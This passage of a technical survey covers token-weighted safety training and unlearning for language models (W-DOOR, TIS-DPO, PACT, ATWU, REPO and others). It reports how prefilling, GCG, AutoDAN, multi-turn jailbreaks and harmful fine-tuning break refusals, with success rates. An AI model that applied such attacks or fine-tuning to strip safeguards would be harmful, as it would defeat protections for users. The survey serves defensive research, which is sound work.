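The counts alone are weak evidence. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so if the two models differ at all, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. Bach and colleagues got stronger evidence by lowering the logits of these tokens at each step of text generation, in proportion to the gap between the models. When the attacker supplied the first four tokens, this cut the success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 47.5% to 0.2%, while MMLU fell from 68.0% to 66.8%.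 Safety training must therefore still have made safe continuations more likely after a harmful opening, but not by enough to decide the outcome.

Running two models for every answer takes a lot of compute, so they also trained the effect into a single model. The success rate of a stronger prefilling attack fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B. On Llama 2 7B Chat it fell from 23.0% to 0.5%, and recovery examples like those Qi and colleagues used did almost as well, at 0.8%.

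### A response as a sequence of decisions

Training on recovery examples gives every token of a refusal equal weight. Weighting the tokens by importance requires an estimate of what each one contributes. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) supplied the theory behind most such estimates.

They treat writing a response as a series of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the request plus the response so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token, which joins the text to form the next state. Each action may earn a reward $r$, although a trainer who rates only whole responses gives a single reward at the end. The value $V^*$ of a state measures the reward still to come if the best possible model writes the rest. "Best" here means earning the most reward after a deduction for straying from the reference model. For this best model, $\pi^*$, Rafailov and colleagues show that

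$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The left side uses only two models' probabilities for one token. The right side is the token's advantage, which is its immediate reward plus the change it makes to the response's expected future reward.

Suppose a reference model opens with "I" 20% of the time and otherwise with "Sure". After "I" it continues with "cannot" half the time, and after "Sure" it never refuses. A response with "I cannot" has a reward of 2.2 (the logarithm of 9), any other response has a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The best model then opens with "I" 56% of the time and follows it with "cannot" 90% of the time. The log-ratio is 1.02 for "I" and 0.59 for "cannot". It is higher for "I", even though "I" has no reward by itself, because "I" makes the refusal possible.

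In theory, then, the ratio solves credit assignment, but in practice nobody has the best model. The usual substitute is a model trained with DPO, whose loss depends only on the sum of the log-ratios across each response. Many ways of dividing that sum among the tokens fit a given pair of responses equally well. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO does achieve some credit assignment, but its loss doesn't force the model to assign "I" the credit it should get.

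### TIS-DPO

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, turned such ratios into weights. They compare a model $\pi^+$ that favours good responses with a model $\pi^-$ that favours bad ones:

$$w_t = \exp\left(\mu\cdot\text{clamp}\left(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi^-(y_t|x,y_{<t})},\,-0.5,\,1.5\right)\right)$$

The clamp replaces any value outside the range with the nearer limit, so a few extreme ratios can't dominate training. For a preferred response, $\mu$ is 1 and the weights run from 0.61 to 4.48. For a rejected response, $\mu$ is −1 and the weights run from 0.22 to 1.65, with the highest weights on tokens that are more likely under the bad model. Each weight multiplies its token's log-ratio inside the DPO loss.

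Liu and colleagues built the two contrasting models in three ways. The method that needed the least compute gave one model two different instructions, to be a harmless assistant or a harmful one. Another trained one copy on the preferred responses and one on the rejected responses. The most effective method trained one copy with DPO on the original pairs and the other with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. For models trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, the table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that Llama Guard, an automatic judge, rated safe.

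| Training | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without token weights | 74.4 | 81.2 |
| Weights from two instructions | 75.9 | 80.1 |
| Weights from training on each kind of response | 89.6 | 93.6 |
| Weights from DPO and reversed DPO | 96.7 | 98.7 |

With all weights equal, the Llama score was 74.9%, so nearly all of the gain came from weighting the tokens unequally. With random weights it was 21%, but this comparison is less useful than it looks. Liu and colleagues describe the random weights as numbers between the two clamp limits. If that description is literal, a quarter of the weights would be negative and would train the model in the wrong direction.

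The two-instruction method did better when the model itself wrote the responses, raising the safe share from 49.8% under DPO to 68.3%. Liu and colleagues think the instructions give poor estimates for text unlike the model's own. The quality of the weights therefore depends on the contrast between the models that supply them.

### DOOR: separate losses for refusing and forgetting

TIS-DPO keeps the DPO loss and changes the weights inside it. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that this loss is itself a poor way to teach refusal. Their analysis treats each response as a single token. Let $r_+$ be the refusal's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and $r_-$ the same ratio for the harmful answer. Apart from a constant, DPO raises the refusal's logit and lowers the harmful answer's with the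 same force:

$$m = \frac{r_-^\beta}{r_+^\beta + r_-^\beta}$$

At the start, both ratios are 1 and $m$ is 0.5. Suppose the harmful answer becomes 10,000 times less likely while the refusal stays equally likely. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the value in their experiments, $m$ falls to about 0.01. The model has almost stopped learning to refuse because it has learned to avoid one harmful answer. DPO also has no term to keep other responses from becoming more likely, so likelihood displacement can occur.

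Their method, DOOR (Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal), gives each aim its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log\pi_\theta(y^+|x,y^-_{<k}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the refusal $y^+$ after a harmful opening of random length, $y^-_{<k}$, much as in the recovery examples. The second is the NPO penalty on the whole harmful answer. The training signal for refusal no longer depends on the gap between the two responses and weakens only as the refusal becomes likely. Cross-entropy also lowers the probability of the alternatives.

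Zhao and colleagues obtained harmful answers by fine-tuning a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests and then using it to generate more examples. They also added a cross-entropy term on ordinary requests and gave it 80% of the total weight.

### W-DOOR: weights for the words of a refusal

The weighted version, W-DOOR, multiplies the cross-entropy on each refusal token by

$$w_t = \exp\left(\frac{r_t}{\tau}\right) = \left(\frac{\pi^*(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

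Here $r_t$ is the log-ratio of the two probabilities, which serves as the token's reward. Ideally $\pi^*$ would be a perfectly safe model, but Zhao and colleagues approximate it with one trained on preference pairs, for example with DPO. Although they criticise DPO, a model trained with it can still supply the weights, because it only has to raise the probability of the important words in a refusal by more than that of the others. It doesn't have to refuse reliably.

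The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the weights differ. The main experiments use $\tau = 5$, which means taking the fifth root of each ratio. The table shows the calculation for the refusal "I cannot help", using invented probabilities.

| Token | Reference model | DPO model | $r_t$ | Weight at $\tau=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 1.04 |
| cannot | 0.02 | 0.64 | 3.47 | 2.00 |
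| help | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.29 | 0.94 |

The word "cannot" receives about half of the total weight. If $\tau$ were 1, the weights would be 1.2, 32 and 0.75, and "cannot" would receive 94% of the total, leaving almost no training signal for the other words.

The weight of "I" depends only on the two probabilities in its own row. It would be 1.04 whether the DPO model followed "I" with "cannot" 99% of the time or almost never. It also can't exceed 1.15, because the reference model already gives "I" a probability of 0.5, which the DPO model can at most double. The formula picks out the word at which the two models differ most, which is often the clearest word of the refusal, but it can miss the earlier word that led to it.

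Zhao and colleagues' own examples show a similar pattern. When the refusal followed a harmful opening, words such as "cannot" received high weights, though with some noise. Without such an opening, most of the weight went to words that had little to do with the refusal.

W-DOOR also applies the NPO penalty to each harmful token separately, so the penalty on "diary" can fade before the penalty on "drawer". But every token, including "the", starts with the same penalty.

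### What the weights added

Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the Llama results as percentages. "Recovery training" means training with cross-entropy on refusals that follow harmful openings, without the NPO penalty. DPO used the same harmful openings. Circuit Breaker is a publicly released model that its developers trained separately.

| Method | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn attack | HellaSwag | XSTest refusals |
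|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 40.9 |
| Circuit Breaker | 33.8 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 57.4 | 40.4 |
| Recovery training | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 | 56.4 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 | 56.5 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 44.0 |

Recovery training provides most of the protection against prefilling. The NPO penalty helps more with GCG and AutoDAN, and the token weights make little further difference there. The weights seem to protect general ability, since W-DOOR keeps nearly all of the original HellaSwag score. The benefit was smaller on Gemma, where the HellaSwag score was 53.6% originally, 50.4% after DOOR, 50.7% after W-DOOR and 47.8% after DPO.

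The weights helped most against multi-turn attacks, which lead up to a harmful request over several messages. On Gemma, these attacks succeeded 52.5% of the time against DOOR and 34.7% against W-DOOR, although neither had trained on conversations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the weighting encourages refusal after a long harmful opening. W-DOOR still failed against nearly half of the attacks on Llama, where Circuit Breaker did far better.

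The comparison with DPO supports the gradient analysis. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave the refusal's words an even lower probability than the original model did, and it resisted prefilling much less than the model with recovery training. W-DOOR also lowered the probability of harmful tokens far into the response more than DOOR did. Zhao and colleagues think this is because W-DOOR puts less weight on unimportant words in the refusal that also occur in harmful answers. Raising the probability of those words would counteract the penalty on the harmful answer.

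The XSTest column is hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues present it as a measure of over-refusal, but 40.9% would be a remarkably high rate for the original Llama on safe questions alone. A model that refused every unsafe question in XSTest and no safe ones would refuse 44.4% of the whole set. If the column covers the whole set, W-DOOR's 44.0% could reflect a better ability to tell safe questions from unsafe ones rather than over-refusal.

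### Later evidence that a few tokens carry refusal

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looked for safety tokens across the whole vocabulary. They had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answer harmful questions safely. At each position, they subtracted the base model's probability for every next token from the chat model's, then averaged the differences for each token. The ten highest-scoring tokens were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

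They then changed the logits of the top 50 tokens while Qwen 2.5 7B answered harmful prompts. Without changes, 33.5% of the attacks succeeded. Adding 5 to each of the 50 logits cut the success rate to 0.5%, while the same change to 50 random tokens gave 35.0%. Banning the 50 safety tokens raised the rate to 41.5%.

Boosting these tokens is therefore enough to prevent nearly all harmful answers, but adding 5 to a logit multiplies a token's odds by about 148. With a boost that large, some answers may have been safe only because they made no sense. The ban is weaker evidence that refusal depends on these tokens. More than half of the answers were still safe without "I", "cannot" or any of the other 48, so the model must have had other ways of avoiding harm.

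Their method, PACT, uses the list to preserve safety while a customer fine-tunes a model. It adds a penalty when the model's relative probabilities for the 50 tokens drift from those of the original chat model, with more weight on higher-scoring tokens. In one test, 500 of the 5,000 training examples were harmful and the rest were mathematics problems from GSM8K. Ordinary fine-tuning left Qwen with an attack success rate of 94.5% on HarmBench. The position-weighted loss from Qi and colleagues reduced this to 80.0%, and PACT reduced it to 29.5%. Mathematics accuracy was 80.9% with PACT, 81.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 56.0% with the position-weighted loss.

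Choosing a few tokens explains only part of this success. In a similar test with news classification, penalizing the whole vocabulary left an attack success rate of 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens reduced the rate to 69.0%, and weighting them by score reduced it to 51.5%. The biggest improvement, to 10.5%, came from mixing in the original model's predictions given the response but not the harmful request.

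"I" comes first on PACT's list but gets little weight in the W-DOOR example, mainly because the two methods use different models for comparison. A base model rarely opens its answer to a harmful request with "I", so comparing against it gives the word a high score. A reference model that has already had some safety training often opens with "I", so the ratio gives the word almost no weight.

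## 2025 to 2026: choosing which tokens of an unwanted response to penalise

W-DOOR gives different weights to the tokens of a refusal, but every token of the harmful answer starts with the same penalty. From 2025 onwards, several methods tried to penalise the unwanted response more selectively. Most come from research on forgetting facts, not from safety training. They assess each token using outside labels, other models, the model's own uncertainty or confidence, or a test of whether the penalty would damage something worth keeping.

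Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, recur in this work. TOFU covers 200 invented authors, and the usual task is to make the model forget 20 of them. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help with biological or cyber attacks. A lower WMDP score means more forgetting, down to the 25% expected from guessing.

### Labels and traces from outside the loss

Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, proposed Selective Unlearning, which penalises only the tokens relevant to the unwanted information and leaves pronouns, prepositions and general nouns alone. It chooses tokens using a score that compares the predictions of two helper models, one fine-tuned on the forget set and one on the retain set. In their tests with two benchmarks and six unlearning algorithms, models trained this way forgot the target text and kept much more of their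 general ability.

Results were less favourable in a later rerun by Yüce and colleagues, who tested two versions of the method on TOFU with Llama 3.2 1B. An automatic judge marked the answers to several rewordings of each question, and the worst case counted. With language models as helpers, the method removed 31.3% of the target knowledge and 4.1% of the rest. With simple models that count short word sequences, it removed 55.4% and 15.8% respectively. A penalty that fades as each token becomes unlikely, without picking out the relevant tokens, removed 50.0% and 8.5%, so on these figures the helper models added little.

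Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, looked inside the model instead. A transformer's feedforward layers work by adding stored vectors $v_i$ to the model's running representation of the text, each multiplied by an activation $m_i$. The inner product of $m_iv_i$ with a token's embedding $e_w$ measures how far that vector pushes the model towards the token $w$. SafeLLM scores each token of a harmful answer by

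$$(m_iv_i\cdot e_w)\times\log P(w)$$

and selects the token with the highest score. It then finds the layers whose removal most reduces that token's probability, and edits their weights with a formula that limits the change for harmless inputs. The scoring formula is odd. A log-probability is never positive, so taken literally the highest score would often go to a token that the layer pushes against. Presumably the code uses its absolute value.

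SafeLLM still reduced successful jailbreaks more than DPO did. When jailbreaks were added to new harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat succeeded 84.1% of the time before training, 24.5% after DPO and 7.9% after SafeLLM. The win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 93.6% to 89.1% with SafeLLM and to 86.7% with DPO. On a second helpfulness test, SafeLLM scored 82.7%, below DPO's 85.4%. DPO is the closest method here to a uniform penalty, but the two methods differ in so many ways that the comparison is little evidence of how the choice of tokens affects the results.

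Li and colleagues' perplexity figures cast doubt on their description of the forgetting as irreversible. On harmful text, the model's perplexity rose from 17 to 7.9 billion. A model that assigned equal probability to each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000. The edited model must still recognise the harmful continuation in some way, because it assigns that continuation far less probability than uniform guessing would.

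The third outside source is a set of word-by-word labels of harmful answers, which Li and colleagues made to train the streaming content monitor in *From Judgment to Interference*. The monitor checks an answer while another model writes it, and stops the answer once it has counted enough harmful tokens. It classified answers about as well as systems that process the whole answer, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) above 0.95, after processing only the first 18% of the tokens on average. Li and colleagues also used the monitor to label tokens for safety training, and report a higher harmlessness score than with DPO.

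The monitor's score for a token estimates whether the whole answer will turn out harmful, given the request and everything written so far. This suits monitoring, but it is a less precise guide to which tokens to penalise. In the answer about the sister's diary, for example, the harmless word "Wait" could score highly just because of the request before it.

### Uncertainty as a sign of content

Two methods from 2026 need no labels and no second model. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, start from the observation that a model is rarely in doubt about a word like "the", whereas a name or an occupation has many plausible rivals. Their Entropy-guided Token Weighting (ETW) measures this doubt with the entropy of the model's prediction at each position, $H_t=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$, and gives each of the $n$ tokens in a response the weight

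$$w_t=\frac{nH_t}{\sum_j H_j}$$

The weights average 1, so the total penalty stays about the same and only its distribution changes.

Entropy contains information that the probability of the actual token does not. Suppose the actual tokens at two positions each have a probability of 0.5. At the first position, one other token has the remaining 0.5, so the entropy is 0.69. At the second, fifty other tokens have 0.01 each, so the entropy is 2.65. If the response contained only these two tokens, their weights would be 0.41 and 1.59.

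The table compares ETW with uniform gradient ascent on TOFU. The distance is the negative base-10 logarithm of the p-value from a statistical test comparing each unlearned model with a model never trained on the 20 authors. A distance below 1.3 means the test showed no clear difference between the two models.

| Model | Distance, uniform | Distance, ETW | Ability lost, uniform | Ability lost, ETW |
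|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.64 | 0.49 | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.74 | 0.33 | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.17 | 2.00 | 1.3% | 1.8% |

On WMDP, Koh and colleagues compared the methods at settings where each had cut a 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 45% to about 35%. ETW scored 36.5% on the biology questions, against 39.8% for the uniform penalty, and both scored 29.8% on cybersecurity. A much cruder rule, which penalised only named entities, matched ETW on biology and did slightly better on cybersecurity, at 28.6%.

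Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, combined entropy with a more direct test. Their method, TokenUnlearn, hides all the nouns in the question and measures how much the log-probability of each answer token changes:

$$\Delta_t=\left|\log p(y_t\mid\text{full context})-\log p(y_t\mid\text{masked context})\right|$$

It rescales this change and the entropy to run from 0 to 1 within each response, then adds them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to score each token. One version penalises only the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. Another gives every token a weight that rises with its score.

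On TOFU with Llama 2 7B, Wu and Zhou measured extraction strength, which is higher when a model needs to see less of an answer to complete the rest. Gradient ascent on every token lowered it from 0.81 to 0.16 for the authors to be forgotten, but also from 0.84 to 0.42 for the others. Restricting the penalty to the top fifth of tokens gave 0.07 and 0.63, both better. The same restriction improved NPO in much the same way.

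The gains on WMDP were smaller, and mostly in how much general knowledge the model kept, as measured by MMLU. With Qwen 3 8B, uniform NPO cut the biology score from 75.9% to 42.6% and MMLU from 66.3% to 57.1%. Penalising only the top fifth of tokens gave 40.8% and 61.6%. Graded weights did not always help. With gradient ascent on Llama 2, they left MMLU at 51.6%, compared with 53.2% for uniform weights.

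Penalising only a fifth of the tokens also makes the total penalty smaller, which reduces damage whichever tokens are chosen. Only a comparison with a random fifth could separate this effect from the effect of choosing particular tokens. There is some evidence that the choice matters, because penalising a selected 60% of the tokens made the model forget less, and did more damage, than penalising the selected 20%.

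The two methods treat words repeated from the question differently. For example, an answer about an author usually begins with the author's name. When the question is visible, the name is easy to predict, so its entropy is low, and Koh and colleagues regard such repetitions as structural. TokenUnlearn hides the nouns in the question, so the model can hardly predict the name, which should then get one of the highest scores in the answer. In the diary example, the words treated differently would include "sister" and "diary".

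### Confidence as a brake

The natural alternative to entropy is the probability of the unwanted token itself. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, weight each token's gradient-ascent gradient by

$$w_t=\beta\,\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the token's current probability. The expression resembles NPO's weight for a whole response, with $1-p_t$ in place of the reference model's probability. The weight is high while the model is still confident in the token and fades as the token disappears.

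A token with a high weight can still get a weak push, because unweighted gradient ascent pushes its logit by only $1-p_t$, which is tiny when the model is nearly sure of the token. The last column below multiplies the weight by $1-p_t$, with $\beta$ set to 2.

| Probability of the token | Push from gradient ascent | CALIBURN's weight | Resulting push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.02 |
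| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.38 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The penalty has the most effect on tokens of middling probability. It has relatively little effect on tokens that training has already suppressed or, at least at first, on those the model predicts with near certainty, such as a predictable "the". CALIBURN therefore conflicts less with the entropy rule than its weights suggest.

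Yang and colleagues tested CALIBURN without a retain set. Zephyr 7B originally scored 63.7% on WMDP's biology questions and 58.1% on MMLU. Uniform gradient ascent reduced both scores to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. NPO left them at 62.7% and 56.9%, so the model had forgotten almost nothing. CALIBURN reduced them to 28.4% and 51.4%. Its loss of nearly seven points on MMLU is still substantial. RMU, which disturbs the model's internal representations and uses retained examples, cut the biology score to 31.9% while keeping MMLU at 57.2%.

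A second experiment removed knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Llama 3.2 3B, with a test extended from the MUSE benchmark. Training on 132 questions and answers cut the knowledge score from 40.0 to 0.7 and lowered MMLU by 1.4 points. Computing the loss for single tokens contributed more to the drop in the knowledge score than using $1-p_t$ in place of a fixed reference model. When Yang and colleagues computed the loss for whole responses instead, the score fell only to 35.0. When they kept single tokens but used a fixed reference model, it fell to 21.2.

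### Sparing what the model should keep

Entropy and confidence are indirect signs that a token is safe to penalise. Yüce and colleagues defined the thing itself. For token $i$ of the forget set, they define the retain conflict as

$$\kappa_i=\min_\theta\left[R(\theta)-R^*+\ell_i(\theta)-\ell^{\min}\right]$$

Here $R(\theta)$ is the loss on the retain set for a model with parameters $\theta$, $R^*$ is the lowest value that loss can reach, $\ell_i$ is the forget loss on the token and $\ell^{\min}$ is the lowest possible forget loss. The conflict is near zero if some model could suppress the token and still do as well as possible on the retained text. Such a model should exist when the token is an invented author's profession, but probably not when it is the word "the" in the same sentence.

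Computing $\kappa_i$ directly would require training a separate model for every token. Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU) instead learns the weights during unlearning. A small scorer turns the model's internal representation $h_t$ of each token into a weight $\sigma(u\cdot h_t)$, where $u$ is a learned vector. Because $u$ starts at zero, every token begins with a weight of 0.5. Training then alternates between the model and the scorer. Both use the same combined loss, with extra terms that push the weights towards 0 or 1 and keep their average near a chosen fraction.

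Because the average weight is fixed, giving one token more weight leaves less for the others. The scorer lowers the loss most by giving weight to tokens whose forget loss is already low, which are those the model has suppressed. Training on the retain set keeps restoring the probability of common words, so their forget loss stays high and they lose weight. Yüce and colleagues prove that the best solution selects only forget-specific tokens if these separate cleanly from common ones and the chosen share isn't too large. They concede that the separation may be only approximate in natural language.

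The forget loss is $p^\beta\log p$, which is lowest at $p=e^{-1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ were 0.5, training would lower a token's probability to about 0.14 and no further. ATWU also puts the learned weight into the exponent, which reduces the penalty on doubtful tokens early in training.

On TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B, ATWU removed 95.2% of the target knowledge and 3.5% of the rest, while uniform gradient ascent with a retain loss removed 39.7% and 17.3% respectively. MMLU scores hardly changed. On RWKU, a benchmark of knowledge about real public figures, the uniform method removed slightly more of the target knowledge (81.9% against 81.4%), but it also removed 36.7% of the related knowledge, compared with 22.7% for ATWU.

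The most informative result compares rules for choosing tokens on the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. "Detection" is the probability, in per cent, that a rule scores a randomly chosen forget-specific token above a randomly chosen structural one, so 50 is no better than chance.

| Tokens to penalise | Detection | Knowledge removed | Other knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns only | 67–68 | 40.9% | 5.6% |
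| High entropy (ETW) | 67–68 | 48.7% | 9.3% |
| High confidence (WGA) | 33 | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Low confidence, with a bounded loss (SatImp) | 67–68 | 64.7% | 4.1% |
| ATWU | 75 | 84.4% | 6.3% |
| Correct labels, gradient ascent | 100 | 47.4% | 7.9% |
| Correct labels, bounded loss | 100 | 90.2% | 3.9% |

Selecting tokens by the model's confidence is worse than chance at finding the relevant ones, because the tokens predicted most confidently are mostly function words. Yet WGA, a weighted gradient ascent method from 2025 that relies on confidence, did no worse overall than the entropy rule. WGA lowers a token's weight as the token becomes less likely, which prevents overshooting, much as in CALIBURN. ETW lacks this safeguard. As the model forgets a token, its prediction at that position usually becomes less certain, and the token's weight can even rise.

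In the last two rows, both methods had perfect knowledge of which tokens to penalise. Gradient ascent did no better than it did with the crude rules, while a bounded loss came close to complete forgetting. Much of the improvement that these papers attribute to better token selection may therefore come from the loss function. These were single runs, however, and Yüce and colleagues found that several older methods improved markedly with careful tuning.

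*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to preference pairs. A rejected response can share content with the preferred one, such as correct arithmetic before a wrong conclusion, and DPO raises the probability of that content in one response while lowering it in the other. GAW-PO weights each rejected token's log-ratio in the DPO loss according to whether penalising the token would work against the preferred response.

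The test uses gradients. Let $g_t$ be the direction in which the parameters would move to make rejected token $t$ more likely. Let $g_{\text{pair}}$ be the corresponding direction for the preferred response to the same request, and $g_{\text{global}}$ the average of these over the whole dataset. Then

$$s_t=\max(g_t\cdot g_{\text{pair}},\;g_t\cdot g_{\text{global}}),\qquad w_t=\sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_j|s_j|}\right)$$

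A large positive $s_t$ means that making the rejected token more likely would also make the preferred text more likely. Penalising that token would make the preferred text less likely, so the token gets a low weight.

In this example, the model has only two parameters. The preferred response, "I can't help you read your sister's diary", has $g_{\text{pair}}=(2,1)$, and the dataset average is $g_{\text{global}}=(0,1)$. The gradients for four words of the rejected response are invented.

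| Rejected token | $g_t$ | Product with pair | Product with average | $s_t$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sister | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.27 |
| the | (−1, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.38 |
| take | (−1, −1) | −3 | −1 | −1 | 0.56 |
| drawer | (0, −2) | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0.62 |

The word "sister" gets the smallest penalty because it also appears in the refusal. "The" is unrelated to this refusal but supports preferred text in general, so the second comparison lowers its penalty. For "take", the maximum discards the lower product, −3, which would have given a weight of 0.68 instead of 0.56.

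The weights can only range from 0.27 to 0.73, so GAW-PO always penalises shared words at more than a quarter of the ordinary rate. In the real method, each gradient has about 160 million entries and comes from a small adapter attached to the model. Computing the weights for 209,000 pairs took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run.

The tests covered mathematics, reasoning, code and general questions, but included no safety benchmark. On OLMo 3 7B, GAW-PO averaged 42.0% over 11 benchmarks, against 41.0% for DPO and 41.3% for TIS-DPO. That comparison is doubtful because GAW-PO trained at five times the learning rate of the other two. When Dutulescu and colleagues trained DPO at the same rate, the two methods performed similarly at the larger values of $\beta$.

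The difference between DPO and GAW-PO appeared when $\beta$ was very small, which lets the model move far from its reference. At 0.002, the model trained with DPO lost almost all of its ability, while GAW-PO averaged 47.8%, its best result. Giving every rejected token GAW-PO's mean weight of 0.489 produced an average of 45.7%, and random weights produced 44.5%. Most of the improvement over DPO therefore came from a weaker penalty. The choice of tokens added about two points on average, and more than half of that came from a single coding test, where GAW-PO scored 75.4% and the uniform weight 62.4%.

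Individual weights look sensible. In one rejected answer, the marks that open a code block got a high weight because the request allowed only bare data. The same marks got a low weight in another rejected answer, where the request had no such rule, and no method based on parts of speech could make that distinction.

It is unclear how well this would work with refusals, which share little text with detailed harmful answers. If every preferred response in a dataset were a refusal, the average direction would mainly point towards refusing, and it might protect "the" little more than "drawer".

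### Erasing the difference between toxic and harmless tokens

All the methods so far except SafeLLM act on the probability of the output. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) introduces REPO, whose loss does not include the probability of the toxic response. REPO attaches a small classifier to the model's last layer and trains it to predict, from each token's internal representation, whether the token belongs to a toxic or a harmless continuation of the same prompt. It trains the language model to make the two kinds of representation indistinguishable to the classifier. A second loss term keeps the model's predictions on the harmless text close to those of the reference model.

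REPO has no explicit rule for selecting tokens, but its changes were selective. On a sample prompt, they fell almost entirely on the toxic words and in the deeper layers, whereas DPO and NPO changed many tokens slightly. When the classifier used averages over short stretches of text instead of single tokens, the changes spread out and the trade-off between toxicity and fluency got worse.

On GPT-2 small, an automatic toxicity score for responses to new prompts fell from 0.51 to 0.19, while perplexity on ordinary text stayed at 28. On Gemma 2B, MMLU accuracy was 41.8% before REPO and 42.2% after, and NPO and DPO did not lower it either. REPO's advantage was that toxicity was harder to restore. After Sepahvand and colleagues retrained each Gemma model on ten toxic examples, its toxicity score was 0.26 with REPO, 0.30 with DPO and 0.46 with NPO, compared with 0.49 for the original model.

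An adversarial search raised the toxicity of a DPO-trained GPT-2 medium from 0.22 to 0.66, but left the REPO model at 0.21. Retraining the REPO GPT-2 medium on the ten examples did raise its toxicity, from 0.21 to 0.29, and an attack that cancels the shift in the model's activations raised it to 0.31. These are small, old models, and a rude continuation is easier to recognise from its words than dangerous advice is.

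### How many tokens carry the harm

Nearly all of these methods assume that a few tokens carry the unwanted content, which is plausible for facts. In one TOFU answer, "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired", the human labels mark only the last two of the twelve words. TokenUnlearn worked best with 20% of the tokens, and correct labels with a bounded loss removed nearly all of the unwanted content.

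The average harmful answer, by contrast, has 416 words, of which the content monitor labels about 136 as harmful, spread fairly evenly from beginning to end. A method that penalised the top 20% of tokens would miss about 39% of these even if it ranked every word perfectly. SafeLLM targets only the single most harmful token, so it would miss even more. Even if the labels mark too many words, a reader who deleted two words from the diary answer would still know what to do.

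The scoring rules also measure something other than harm. Entropy is high wherever the text could continue in many ways, which is as true of "Wait until your sister has left" in a plan for a surprise party as it is here. Masking finds the words that depend on the request. ATWU comes closer to measuring harm, since it is based on what the model can give up without loss, but "take" and "drawer" have many harmless uses, and the clean separation that its proof requires may not exist.

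Success also means something different for harmful advice than for facts. A model that names the wrong genre for Aysha Al-Hashim has forgotten the fact, but one that sends the diary burglar to the shelf instead of the drawer has given equally harmful advice. The results on TOFU, RWKU and MUSE all concern facts or copyrighted text, where a wrong word is enough. WMDP covers dangerous knowledge, but it tests whether a model can pick the right option, not whether it will write out instructions. Only SafeLLM, REPO and the work on the content monitor involved harmful or toxic responses, and none of them isolates the effect of choosing some tokens of a harmful answer over others. TRACE also penalises selected positions, and was designed for harmful answers from the start.

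## October 2025 to October 2026: suppressing the likely alternatives to a harmful token

However well a method chooses the tokens to penalise, the probability it removes from them moves to other tokens. Tokens that were already likely gain the most, and they often mean much the same as the penalised ones. In the three-word example, most of the probability that "Sure" lost went to "Certainly".

### Forgetting the wording but not the fact

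In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this the squeezing effect, a term from earlier work on fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.2 1B to forget 10% of the invented authors in TOFU. Before unlearning, the model answered that one of them, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After unlearning with NPO, it answered, "She mainly writes in English."

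This counts as forgetting under the usual automatic measures. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and a measure of word overlap fell from 1.00 to 0.20. Gradient ascent scored even better, with zero on both measures, because it left the model only repeating the word "always".

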